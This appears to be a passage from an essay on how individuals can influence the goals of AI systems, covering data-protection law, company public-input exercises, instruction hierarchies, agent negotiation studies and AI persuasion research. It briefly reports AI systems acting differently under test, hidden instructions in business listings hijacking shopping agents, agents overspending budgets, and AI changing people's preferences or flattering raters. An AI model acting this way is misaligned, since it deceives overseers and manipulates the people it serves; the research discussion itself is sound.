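The system refuses her. Data-protection law lets her see the 20% estimate and correct her postcode if it is wrong. The operator might have to explain that she would have got the phone if she lived in a postcode with a 15% default rate, where the expected profit is €4. She can also ask for a human to review the decision. If she shows the reviewer payslips that lower the estimate to 5%, the expected profit rises to €28 and she gets her contract.

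But a right over her own data can't remove a conclusion that the operator draws mostly from other customers' records, which she doesn't control. If she was once a reliable customer there, she could have her record erased, but that would slightly raise the default rate, from 100 out of 500 to 100 out of 499.

She also has no say in the goal. A reviewer with the same information and the same instruction to maximise profit will also refuse her. If the operator valued connecting a customer at €10, the total would rise from −8 to 2 and she would get the phone. The GDPR gives her no right to ask for that. Discrimination law and the GDPR's fairness requirement rule out some goals, but legislators set these limits for everyone.

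### Extending the model to an AI's goals

The reasoning in SCHUFA could extend fairly naturally to goals. The Court applied Article 22 to the earlier step that largely determined the bank's formal decision. If a capable AI usually achieves its goals, adopting a preference about Ruth is such a step, even if every later delivery looks trivial. A legislature could forbid an AI to adopt preferences that would significantly affect an identifiable person unless she agreed, and let her contest those it had already adopted. That would give her close to the influence Cederborg asks for. Copying all of Article 22's exceptions would weaken this protection, though, because a law could then authorise the town to overrule her.

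A regulator would also need to identify the AI's preference. D&B could explain its procedure because people had designed it. A trained AI's preferences for Ruth may not be recorded in a form people can read, and its own account of its goals could be wrong. Inspectors could test how it behaves in many situations, but a capable system might behave differently when it could tell it was being tested.

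The bigger obstacle is that regulators may lack the power to enforce the right. A fine works on a company that wants money and can't escape the courts, but even then it may not deter much. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €40 million, and a 5% chance of having to pay it. The expected cost is €2 million, so breaking the law is still profitable if it brings in €3 million. Money may not matter at all to an AI pursuing its own goals. The regulator could fine its developers, but that would help Ruth only if they could still change the AI.

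D&B was much weaker than the state, yet it kept CK waiting for years through ordinary legal procedures. The delay was tolerable because she could get a phone elsewhere and the courts could still correct the mistake. If an AI ran most of the services she depended on, she might have no other provider and no court able to correct the mistake. If nobody could switch the AI off, a regulator would have to examine its goal before launch, while the developers could still change it and a court could still order them to.

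## Public input and personal settings at AI companies

Developers can still change how today's AI models treat people, and some have asked the public what to change. Users can also adjust their own assistants. But if Ruth's sister asks a chatbot how to get Ruth dressed by eight, Ruth has little influence over the answer, because public input affects rules that apply to everyone and Ruth's settings affect only her own assistant.

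### Asking a thousand people

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers kept the rules with broad support, merged duplicates and turned the result into a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and correct its own answers. They then trained an experimental model on it. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, about disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

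A participant could write a rule, but it was kept only if enough of the others supported it. Ruth might have won support for "let people dress when they please", but she could not have settled anything about her own mornings, because a rule about one woman's dressing gown would have meant nothing to the other voters.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared that document with the views of about 1,000 people:

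1. OpenAI recruited participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.
2. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave their reasons.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time.
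4. Where they disagreed, a researcher drafted changes to the Spec. Separately, an AI system drafted changes and tested whether they brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have filled gaps in the Spec with what people tend to like. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

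OpenAI revised the Spec in September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it used public input to make several improvements to the sections on safety limits and truthfulness. OpenAI had not checked with the participants that its final proposals matched what they meant.

One person could change very little. A participant who reviewed the maximum of 20 prompts, while everyone else reviewed only 5, would have supplied 20 of about 5,000 sets of rankings, or 0.4%. OpenAI also focused on preferences that many participants shared, so an unusual one had little chance of becoming a proposal. It was less willing to change higher-priority rules, so the public had the least influence over the most powerful ones.

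The larger obstacle for Ruth is that OpenAI asked participants to help choose defaults for everyone. Even if one prompt had been about a woman trying to get her sister up earlier, Ruth would have been helping to choose a default for all sisters in that situation. If most participants had preferred the answer with the encouraging five-step plan, that answer would have counted as the public's preference.

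OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents this kind of public input as something the company is still investing in. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. People outside the company can send feedback but have no vote.

### Settings for one person

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which the model receives with each new conversation, and can let the system remember things from earlier conversations. They can also choose a general tone and adjust the assistant's warmth and use of emoji.

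Personal settings can give a user nearly sole control over how their own assistant treats them. If Ruth writes "never suggest that I get up earlier", the assistant should comply, no matter how many other people want her to get up earlier. She can also ask for something nobody else would have proposed, such as a daily reminder to stay in the garden until noon.

Memory also lets Ruth influence the assistant without choosing to. Under the Model Spec, the assistant can adjust some defaults based on hints in the user's history, without being asked. It might stop sending morning reminders because Ruth never answers before noon. It might also infer from a few remarks about feeling tired that she wants help with her routine.

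A developer could go further and train a version of the model on Ruth's own ratings. This might capture wishes she finds hard to put into words, but it would also preserve whatever she rewarded at the time. A model trained in June, after she had been nudged all spring, might learn that she loves the walking group.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) commits to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT override anything above the lowest level of rules, which covers matters such as style. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher. A user who wants an assistant that argues only one side of a question has to ask for it explicitly, because OpenAI doesn't want such defaults to change unnoticed.

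A user can't switch off the highest rules, and one of them reflects a preference about how she lives. Since October 2025 the Spec has included a rule that the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The rule applies even if she disagrees and wants a chatbot as her only company. Most people would probably call it kind. Cederborg's modified parliament would also have allowed the rule without her approval, because the parliament exempts concern for a person's well-being.

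The same is true of the extra safeguards for users under 18. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of these rules, but expert advice about teenagers does not give a teenager a say.

Settings also last only as long as the company supports them. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time before answering and accidentally lowered the "extended" setting too. Users who had chosen longer thinking got shorter thinking until the company restored the setting on 4 February. Later that month OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so anyone who had adjusted their instructions to suit it had to adjust them again for another model.

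### When someone else gives the orders

Ruth has much less control over assistants that other people set up. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, and when two conflict, the higher-ranking one applies. The town examples below show how this would work if the council built its service on an OpenAI model.

| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, for every conversation | No help with violence |
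| System | OpenAI, for particular products or users | Extra safeguards for teenagers |
| Developer | The business or council building the service | "Encourage residents to be up by eight" |
| User | The person using it | "Leave my mornings alone" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can change | No swearing |
| No authority | Quoted text, files and web pages | A message from Ruth that her sister pastes in |

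Under this ranking, the council's instruction overrides Ruth's unless it breaks a higher rule. OpenAI expects competition to restrain developers, since customers can leave a service that imposes too many restrictions. That may work for shopping assistants, but Ruth can't easily change her council. Moving house so that she can keep her dressing gown on seems too much to ask of her.

OpenAI's higher-level rules would still protect her from some things. The company commits to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, including in developers' products. A series of messages designed to make her ashamed of how she spends her mornings might count as manipulation, though a friendly message about the walking group probably wouldn't. Somebody would have to notice the whole series to recognize the problem.

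If her sister is the user, Ruth moves to the bottom row. OpenAI has a good reason to give quoted text no authority, since a web page could otherwise hijack an assistant by including a sentence that looks like an order. But under the same rule, if her sister copies "please stop asking me about this" from Ruth's reply into the chat, the request is only information for the assistant to consider.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should take into account. Claude would consider Ruth's interests but wouldn't take orders from her. Anthropic also wants Claude not to harm or deceive outsiders on a user's behalf.

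### A sister who means well

Suppose Ruth's sister tells ChatGPT that she is worried and wants to get Ruth dressed and out of the house by eight. She makes four requests over a few weeks.

She begins by asking for help with an honest letter to her sister. The assistant should help, probably without a lecture. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and counts it as a mistake if the model first makes him justify the business ethically. She surely deserves as much latitude as that user.

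When the letter fails, she asks for one that appears to come from Ruth's doctor and warns of heart disease. The assistant should refuse, since the letter would deceive Ruth in order to control her.

Then she asks for a month's plan: a phone call every morning, regular mentions of how worried their mother would have been, and no more Sunday lunches until Ruth is up on time. The correct response is much less clear. Everything she tells Ruth might be true, and families do put pressure on each other, but a plan that keeps adding pressure until someone gives in looks a lot like manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has complete information about a user's situation. This one has only the sister's account, which doesn't show whether Ruth is content or hasn't spoken to anyone for a month.

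A sensible assistant might point out how the plan could feel to Ruth and suggest asking her what she wants. The sister can ignore that advice and request the call schedule again. The company's rules on manipulation then determine whether the assistant provides it, and Ruth's objection matters only as evidence about whether those rules apply.

Finally, the sister asks the assistant to send the morning messages itself. OpenAI has added rules for *agents*, systems that take actions such as sending emails. An agent should stay within the scope it agreed with the user, avoid irreversible side effects where it can, and tell the user about them. These rules might stop the assistant from sending forty messages when the sister expected five, but Ruth isn't a party to the agreement about scope.

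In all four cases, the company's rules limit the assistant's methods but not its goal. The assistant is trying to get Ruth dressed by eight because her sister asked it to, and it may look for any permitted way to do so. Its refusal of the fake letter is a worthwhile protection for Ruth, but it doesn't give her a say. A designer's filter that removes malicious preferences but allows well-meant meddling has the same limitation.

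### A public right to shape AI

Some writers think the public should control much more of this process. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a "Right to AI", which would entitle people and communities to help shape and govern the AI systems that affect their lives. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should have a right to shape their city instead of leaving it to planners and markets.

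Proponents of public input give four reasons for it. First, people should have some input into decisions that affect the public, and AI now influences loans, university admissions and political news. Second, models trained on large datasets can miss the values of minorities. Third, if a few companies filter what everyone reads, they could limit what people are able to think for themselves. Fourth, the data used to build the models comes from the public, so the public should have a say in what developers do with it.

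Mushkani and colleagues contrast the right they propose with rights to an explanation or to contest a decision, like those in data-protection law, which apply once a system has been designed. The proposed right would cover the system's objectives and the risks it may take. In practice, it might involve local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together.

They also adapt a ladder that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to separate real citizen power from token consultation. On the lowest of their four rungs, people are consumers who can fill in a survey. On the second, a company takes some feedback but keeps control of the model. OpenAI's exercise seems to belong on this second rung. It went well beyond a feedback form, but OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept.

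Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, is also wary of participation that companies can use for their own ends. He objects that most public participation schemes skip the question of whether AI should be used at all in a given area, such as child protection. Settling that question early can matter a great deal, because withdrawing a system later may not undo its effects. When Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social work there remained automated and staff had already lost some of their skills.

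He describes two degrees of democratic control. The weaker covers only governments' own AI. It requires that citizens know which systems the state uses, that elected lawmakers authorise them, and that a body independent of the executive supervise them. The stronger extends to AI throughout society and the economy, and uses institutions such as *citizens' assemblies*, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate. He accepts that democratic decisions take substantial resources, so people can't make one for each of thousands of algorithms, and that it is often hard to tell who a system affects.

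Even the weaker version would help Ruth if her town had to ask residents whether an AI should arrange their mornings. If they voted no, the parcels would stop arriving at eight, and she would be safe from that system without needing a personal setting.

But these rights belong to the public, and part of Ruth's problem is that the public can outvote her. Lefebvre's right was explicitly collective, and Mushkani and colleagues also emphasise collective empowerment. A local AI council with real power could vote three hundred to one for the walking group. That would be far more democratic than a decision at OpenAI's headquarters, but it would leave Ruth in the same position as any other majority rule.

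Public control and individual say could still work together. An assembly might decide that no town assistant may try to change a resident's habits without the resident's agreement. Ruth could then refuse, but only for as long as the assembly kept that rule.

### Rules that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI with norms that stakeholders negotiate for its role, which suits the sister's case better than a poll would. They argue that combining everyone's preferences into one target is impractical and gives people a reason to misreport what they want. A single target also fits badly with the many different ways people use AI.

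The people with a stake in how a general-purpose assistant behaves include those whom users discuss. Almost everyone is sometimes the worried relative and sometimes the relative being worried about, so people have a reason to look for a rule they could accept in both positions. They might agree that an assistant should help someone raise a concern with a relative, but should stop helping to apply pressure once the relative has clearly said no. Under this rule, Ruth's pasted reply still wouldn't be an order, but the assistant would stop helping to pressure her after reading it.

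The norm allows for differences between roles. A carer's AI assistant might have to keep reminding a patient about her insulin after she has told it to stop, while a town's delivery scheduler should not try to influence when anyone gets dressed. It would be hard to capture that difference in a single ranking of everyone's preferences, because the same person can reasonably want one system to keep reminding her and another to stay silent.

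The negotiation is the difficult part, because millions of people can't sit down together. Somebody has to choose representatives and decide what happens if they don't agree. Employers and others who mostly use assistants to manage people may have more time and money for the talks than the people they manage. The result would also still be a general rule. If Ruth is unusual and wants her sister to keep trying, or wants no contact with any assistant, however polite, the rule won't fit her unless the negotiators let people adjust it for themselves.

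### Why the companies keep the final decision

In its account of the 2025 exercise, OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But it kept the final decision, and gives several reasons.

Participants judged individual answers without seeing the wider effects of a rule. Someone might reasonably like a persuasive political answer in one conversation, but a rule allowing such answers could let a campaign send millions of them. Participants also didn't weigh principles against each other, and they weren't a representative sample of humanity. They couldn't know whether a model would reliably follow a proposed rule, such as one that depended on guessing a user's intentions.

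These are good reasons not to turn poll results directly into rules, but weaker reasons to give the company the last word, since an outside body could weigh the same evidence if OpenAI shared it. Protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm is also one of the Model Spec's three stated goals, and it won't always match what Ruth needs.

OpenAI also argues that its models should not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then have to build in its own view of what is good for society and apply it to every request. It prefers fixed limits and adjustable defaults, with users deciding the rest. This gives users a great deal of freedom but does less for the people they talk about, who get most of their protection from the fixed limits.

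For the same reason, Ruth shouldn't want companies to give users full control. If personal settings could override every rule, her sister could switch off the one that prevents the fake doctor's letter. Somebody other than the user has to protect people outside the conversation, and at present that is mostly the developer.

A company could give those people a more direct say by keeping a register of objections. Ruth might record that its models must not help anyone change how she spends her mornings. This would give her a real veto, but only over that company's models. To apply it, an assistant would have to work out that a user's "my sister" means Ruth, so the company would need to hold data about people who had never signed up for anything. Some people would also misuse the register. A landlord could object to any assistant helping his tenants persuade him to mend the roof, and the company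 would have to decide whether his objection counted.

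## Bargaining through AI agents of unequal ability

Ruth and her sister could each send an AI agent to negotiate their dispute instead of leaving a company to settle it. Parliamentary CEV relies on such delegates, and Cederborg's analysis assumes that each represents its person perfectly. Actual agents differ in ability, so the person with the better agent might get better terms regardless of the merits of her case. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title to refer to disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number.

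Researchers have since measured how much an agent's quality matters by having agents negotiate thousands of deals with each other, most of them sales.

### A market among colleagues

The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office chat system, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

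Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The four runs produced 782 deals. People swapped their belongings based on one of the all-Opus runs, so nobody lost real money by having Haiku.

On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. In one of the more extreme cases, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

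The median price was $12. Suppose an item would sell for that much if both sides had Haiku, and that the two average effects simply add up:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $12.00 |
| Opus | Opus | $12.23 |
| Opus | Haiku | $14.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $9.55 |

A buyer whose agent is Haiku pays $14.68 when the seller's agent is Opus. She would pay $2.45 less if both had Opus, and $2.68 less if both had Haiku. Requiring both sides to use the same model would therefore undo nearly all of her loss, and the choice of model would make little difference.

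A price ceiling would protect the buyer, and one set at $13 would save her $1.68. But whoever set it would have to know roughly what the item was worth, which is hard with a second-hand bike. If the seller wouldn't take less than $13.50, the ceiling would also prevent a sale that both of them wanted. A price floor would protect sellers instead. With a floor of $11, a seller with Haiku who faced an Opus buyer would recover $1.45.

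These estimates are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, which would inflate their estimated advantage. The raw averages show a larger difference, at $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, but they compare different sets of items.

The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. The sample is too small to rule out that some noticed a difference. But these participants could compare their runs side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only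 the deal she got.

### Other models and other markets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over 50 products, including cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets for the buyer. That makes 20,250 negotiations if every pairing ran in full. The buyers and sellers were simulated, so no real person was involved who could notice a bad deal.

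The comparison between strong and weak agents uses the 39 cases in which all the relevant pairings reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, sold to the much weaker GPT-3.5, the buyer paid about 2% more than when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it got 14% less.

These percentages are shares of the price, so they understate how much of the profit a seller can lose by using a weak agent. The dataset includes a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost to the seller of $21,596. At the average discounts in the study, two strong agents would agree on about $25,346, a profit of $3,750. If the seller used GPT-3.5, the price would fall to about $22,311 and the profit to $715. A buyer using GPT-3.5 would overpay by $842.

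Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used newer models in 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. They measured how the two sides divided the *surplus*, the total gain a deal creates. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. Replacing the seller with the smaller GPT-5-mini raised the buyer's share to 52.3%, while replacing the buyer with it lowered that share to 35.2%. As in the earlier study, sellers lost more than buyers did from having a weaker agent.

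But ability explained only part of the results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max are both flagship models, yet when they bargained with other companies' flagships, Gemini got 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and Qwen got 27.3% as a seller. The instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt specified how much value its side lost with every round of delay. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer lost less from delay and about 26% when the seller did.

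Anthropic, by contrast, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The two results may be compatible, because that instruction is mostly advice about style, whereas Liang and Xu changed the value of waiting and told both agents about it. Agents that settle quickly also tend to keep less. On *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and scored 0.55 for the surplus it kept, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75.

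An agent can also fail its user before bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. It ran each experiment five times and compared markets using different models, but did not set strong agents against weak ones. In some runs, a business added fake awards or hidden instructions to its description. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often diverted all the payments when customers' agents used GPT-4o or one of two small open models.

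Agents built on strong and weak models alike usually accepted the first of several offers, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal.

### How well a model can stand in for someone

A skilled negotiator can still ask for the wrong thing if it misjudges what the person it represents wants. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model could answer questions as a particular person would. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses this material to predict each person's answers to other questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes.

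| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with age, gender and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't answer consistently themselves, so an accuracy of 72.8% is better than it sounds. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% accuracy an earlier version of the study became known for was measured relative to people's own consistency. The newer result is about 92% on that scale. But always giving the most common answer would score about 75% on it, so this way of reporting accuracy makes a poor delegate look good.

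The model did worse at predicting choices in games where people could share money, trust each other or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 using the interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21. The model's choices were closer than people's to the choices that would earn the most money. These errors are worrying in a delegate because the games resemble bargaining much more than a survey does.

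*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports weaker results across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. Each model had one person's answers to over 500 questions, but its answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with that person's. The models made people seem more alike and more stereotypical than they are. Park and colleagues' newer model did better on this point, as its answers matched the actual person's more often than they matched those of a simulation given no information about that person.

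Such errors would hurt someone like Ruth. If her delegate filled the gaps in its knowledge with what most people want, it would wrongly assume that she wanted to be dressed by eight. However well it then negotiated, it might get her something she didn't want, such as a place in the walking group.

An AI agent can judge someone's tastes correctly and still buy something they don't want. In Project Deal, Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself.

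### From prices to an AI's goals

These experiments tested single deals over money, using the models of the time. In most of them, a person with a weak agent could lose only part of her budget, and an agent could refuse a bad offer. If delegates were choosing the goal of a powerful AI, refusing might leave Ruth with a goal that the other delegates had chosen without her. There would also be no market price to show that she had made a bad bargain. The 2% and 14% differences therefore don't indicate how much she would lose.

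The experiments show that agents can reach agreements that look orderly while one side does systematically worse. It is less clear whether this will change as models improve. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while flagship models playing against themselves never did. Such obvious mistakes may disappear, but the gap between Gemini and Qwen suggests that very capable agents can still end up with unequal shares.

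In the ten-person parliament, each of the other nine could lose anything from 30 to 101 in a deal with Bill, so a more skilful delegate could do much more damage there than in a market. Equally skilled delegates might settle near the middle, at about 65, but a better delegate for Bill could push the loss towards 101. Nobody has tested this with AI agents, and the result would depend on the rules.

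### Giving everyone an equal delegate

Giving everyone the same model can remedy this inequality, and in the $12 example it worked almost perfectly. But identical models don't always divide the surplus equally. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91.4% of the surplus. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, the seller got most of it. If one of these models represented every buyer and every seller, everyone would have the same model, but people on one side of the market would consistently do worse.

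Designers would also have to equalise computing power, since a faster agent can make its offer first. They might have to equalise the number of agents each person may use as well. Instructions are harder to equalise. If Ruth hates long disputes and tells her delegate so, it may accept worse terms. Making every delegate equally patient would protect her, but her delegate would then ignore her wish to avoid a long dispute.

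*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions related proposals for a baseline service that provides an agent to people who would otherwise go without a good one, and for credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials would work only if someone could measure negotiating ability, which general capability doesn't reliably predict, and if people could choose whom they deal with. Someone selling a bike may have that choice, but Ruth has to deal with the council and neighbours she has, however good their agents are.

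Making the delegates equally able also can't fix a bad fallback. In the parliament, Bill would still insist that the nine lose at least 30 each, even if they had the best delegate imaginable and he had the worst.

### Entitlements that need no bargaining

Designers could instead settle some matters before the talks begin. Suppose Ruth's undisturbed mornings are worth £10 a week to her, and her three hundred neighbours would each pay 10p a week to end them, or £30 in total. If the neighbours may disturb her mornings unless she pays them not to, she would have to offer at least £30, which is more than the mornings are worth to her. If she has a right to undisturbed mornings, the neighbours have to offer her at least £10.

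Her agent's ability still matters if she can sell. Any price between £10 and £30 would leave both sides better off, so equally able agents might settle on £20, while a weak agent might accept £12, which would still leave her £2 better off than refusing. If she can't sell, her agent's ability makes no difference, but she also loses the chance to accept £25 and get up early.

This works only if someone first decides what belongs to whom, and if Ruth's agent respects the limit, which agents don't always do. One small model tested by Zhu and colleagues exceeded its user's budget in 11.76% of negotiations as a buyer, despite clear instructions not to. Liang and Xu recommend that separate software check the profit on each deal when a weaker model is negotiating. This check would prevent a sale below cost, but the Camry seller with GPT-3.5 would still lose four-fifths of the profit, because $22,311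 is above cost.

In the parliament, a fixed entitlement would protect the nine better than equally able delegates would. If each of the nine had a protected fallback of 0, they would give up at most 10 each. Bill would not settle for that little, so there would be no deal for a clever delegate to improve.

### Outside review

Someone could also check the results. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in important transactions, with agents assisting rather than replacing them. But people can make the results worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The AI's proposals created more total gain than the players' own. When it only advised or coached them, they often changed or ignored its suggestions and lost some of that gain. The evidence that delegating helped individuals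 was only suggestive.

The games had clear payoffs, however. When an AI has misunderstood what Ruth wants, her interference may be the only thing that corrects it.

An independent reviewer could follow Anthropic's experiment more closely by running the negotiation again with the two agents swapped. In the $12 example, the two runs would give prices of $14.68 and $9.55. Their average, about $12.12, falls between the two equal-model prices. This method assumes that the reviewer can restart both agents with no memory of the first round. It would not correct for a model that always favours buyers, since swapping two copies of that model changes nothing.

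Reviewing a bargain over an AI's goal would be harder. The reviewer would have to act before the AI adopted the goal, and would need to know what Ruth wants well enough to recognise a bad deal for her. Her delegate may already have failed to do that. Ruth could review the deal herself, but only if she could understand what her delegate had given up and the AI hadn't already persuaded her to accept the deal.

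## Consent given to a persuasive AI

An AI can respect Ruth's veto and still get its way by changing her answer. The veto even makes her a more attractive target, because hers becomes the only mind the AI has reason to change. Without it, the town's AI would add up everyone's utilities, and her neighbours would outweigh her whether or not she agreed.

### When changing a preference pays better than serving it

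Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI whose actions can change how a person judges it. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed *reward function*, which scores everything the AI might do. In this model she has a different reward function for each frame of mind, and the AI can move her from one to another. If she scores each step as she is at that moment, the AI's total over *H* steps is

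$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, $a_t$ is what the AI does, and $\theta_t$ is the person's frame of mind. The AI can raise the total by doing what she likes or by changing what she likes.

In one example, a recommender system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes the theories at first, but after a day of seeing them he believes them. If the system then leaves him alone for a day, he stops believing them.

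| The man's frame of mind | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 10 | −100 |
| As a believer | −100 | 100 |

Leaving the man alone for *H* days scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracies every day loses 100 on the first day, when he objects, and gains 100 on each later day, when he is delighted, for a total of 100*H* − 200. This total is larger from the third day on, and after thirty days it is 2,800, compared with 300 for leaving him alone.

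Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible frames of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. An AI that plans far enough ahead will cause that change if its average long-run score afterward is higher than any it could get without the change.

The result depends on which version of the man does the scoring. Over three days, the totals are:

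| Whose judgment counts | Leaving him alone | Showing him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he is each day | 30 | 100 |
| The man as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| The man as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots to the second row. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

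Developers could make the AI consider only the next step. That would protect the man, since 10 is greater than −100, but it wouldn't prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it.

The same numbers also fit a much more benign case. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert the man, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. Ruth would compare herself to the man, though her neighbours would say she is like Diana.

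### How persuasive current models are

Those scores are invented, so they don't show how easily a real AI can change someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. On average, they moved about 9 points further towards the model's position than a control group did.

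Some changes made the models much more persuasive than others:

- Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.
- Extra training for persuasion could help a lot. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.
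- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

If the last result applies to Ruth, deleting her file would do little to protect her from this kind of persuasion. Checking the AI's claims might help more, because the most persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

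Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. They ran four experiments, with plans registered in advance, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three of the experiments measured changes in political attitudes, again on a 100-point scale:

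| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

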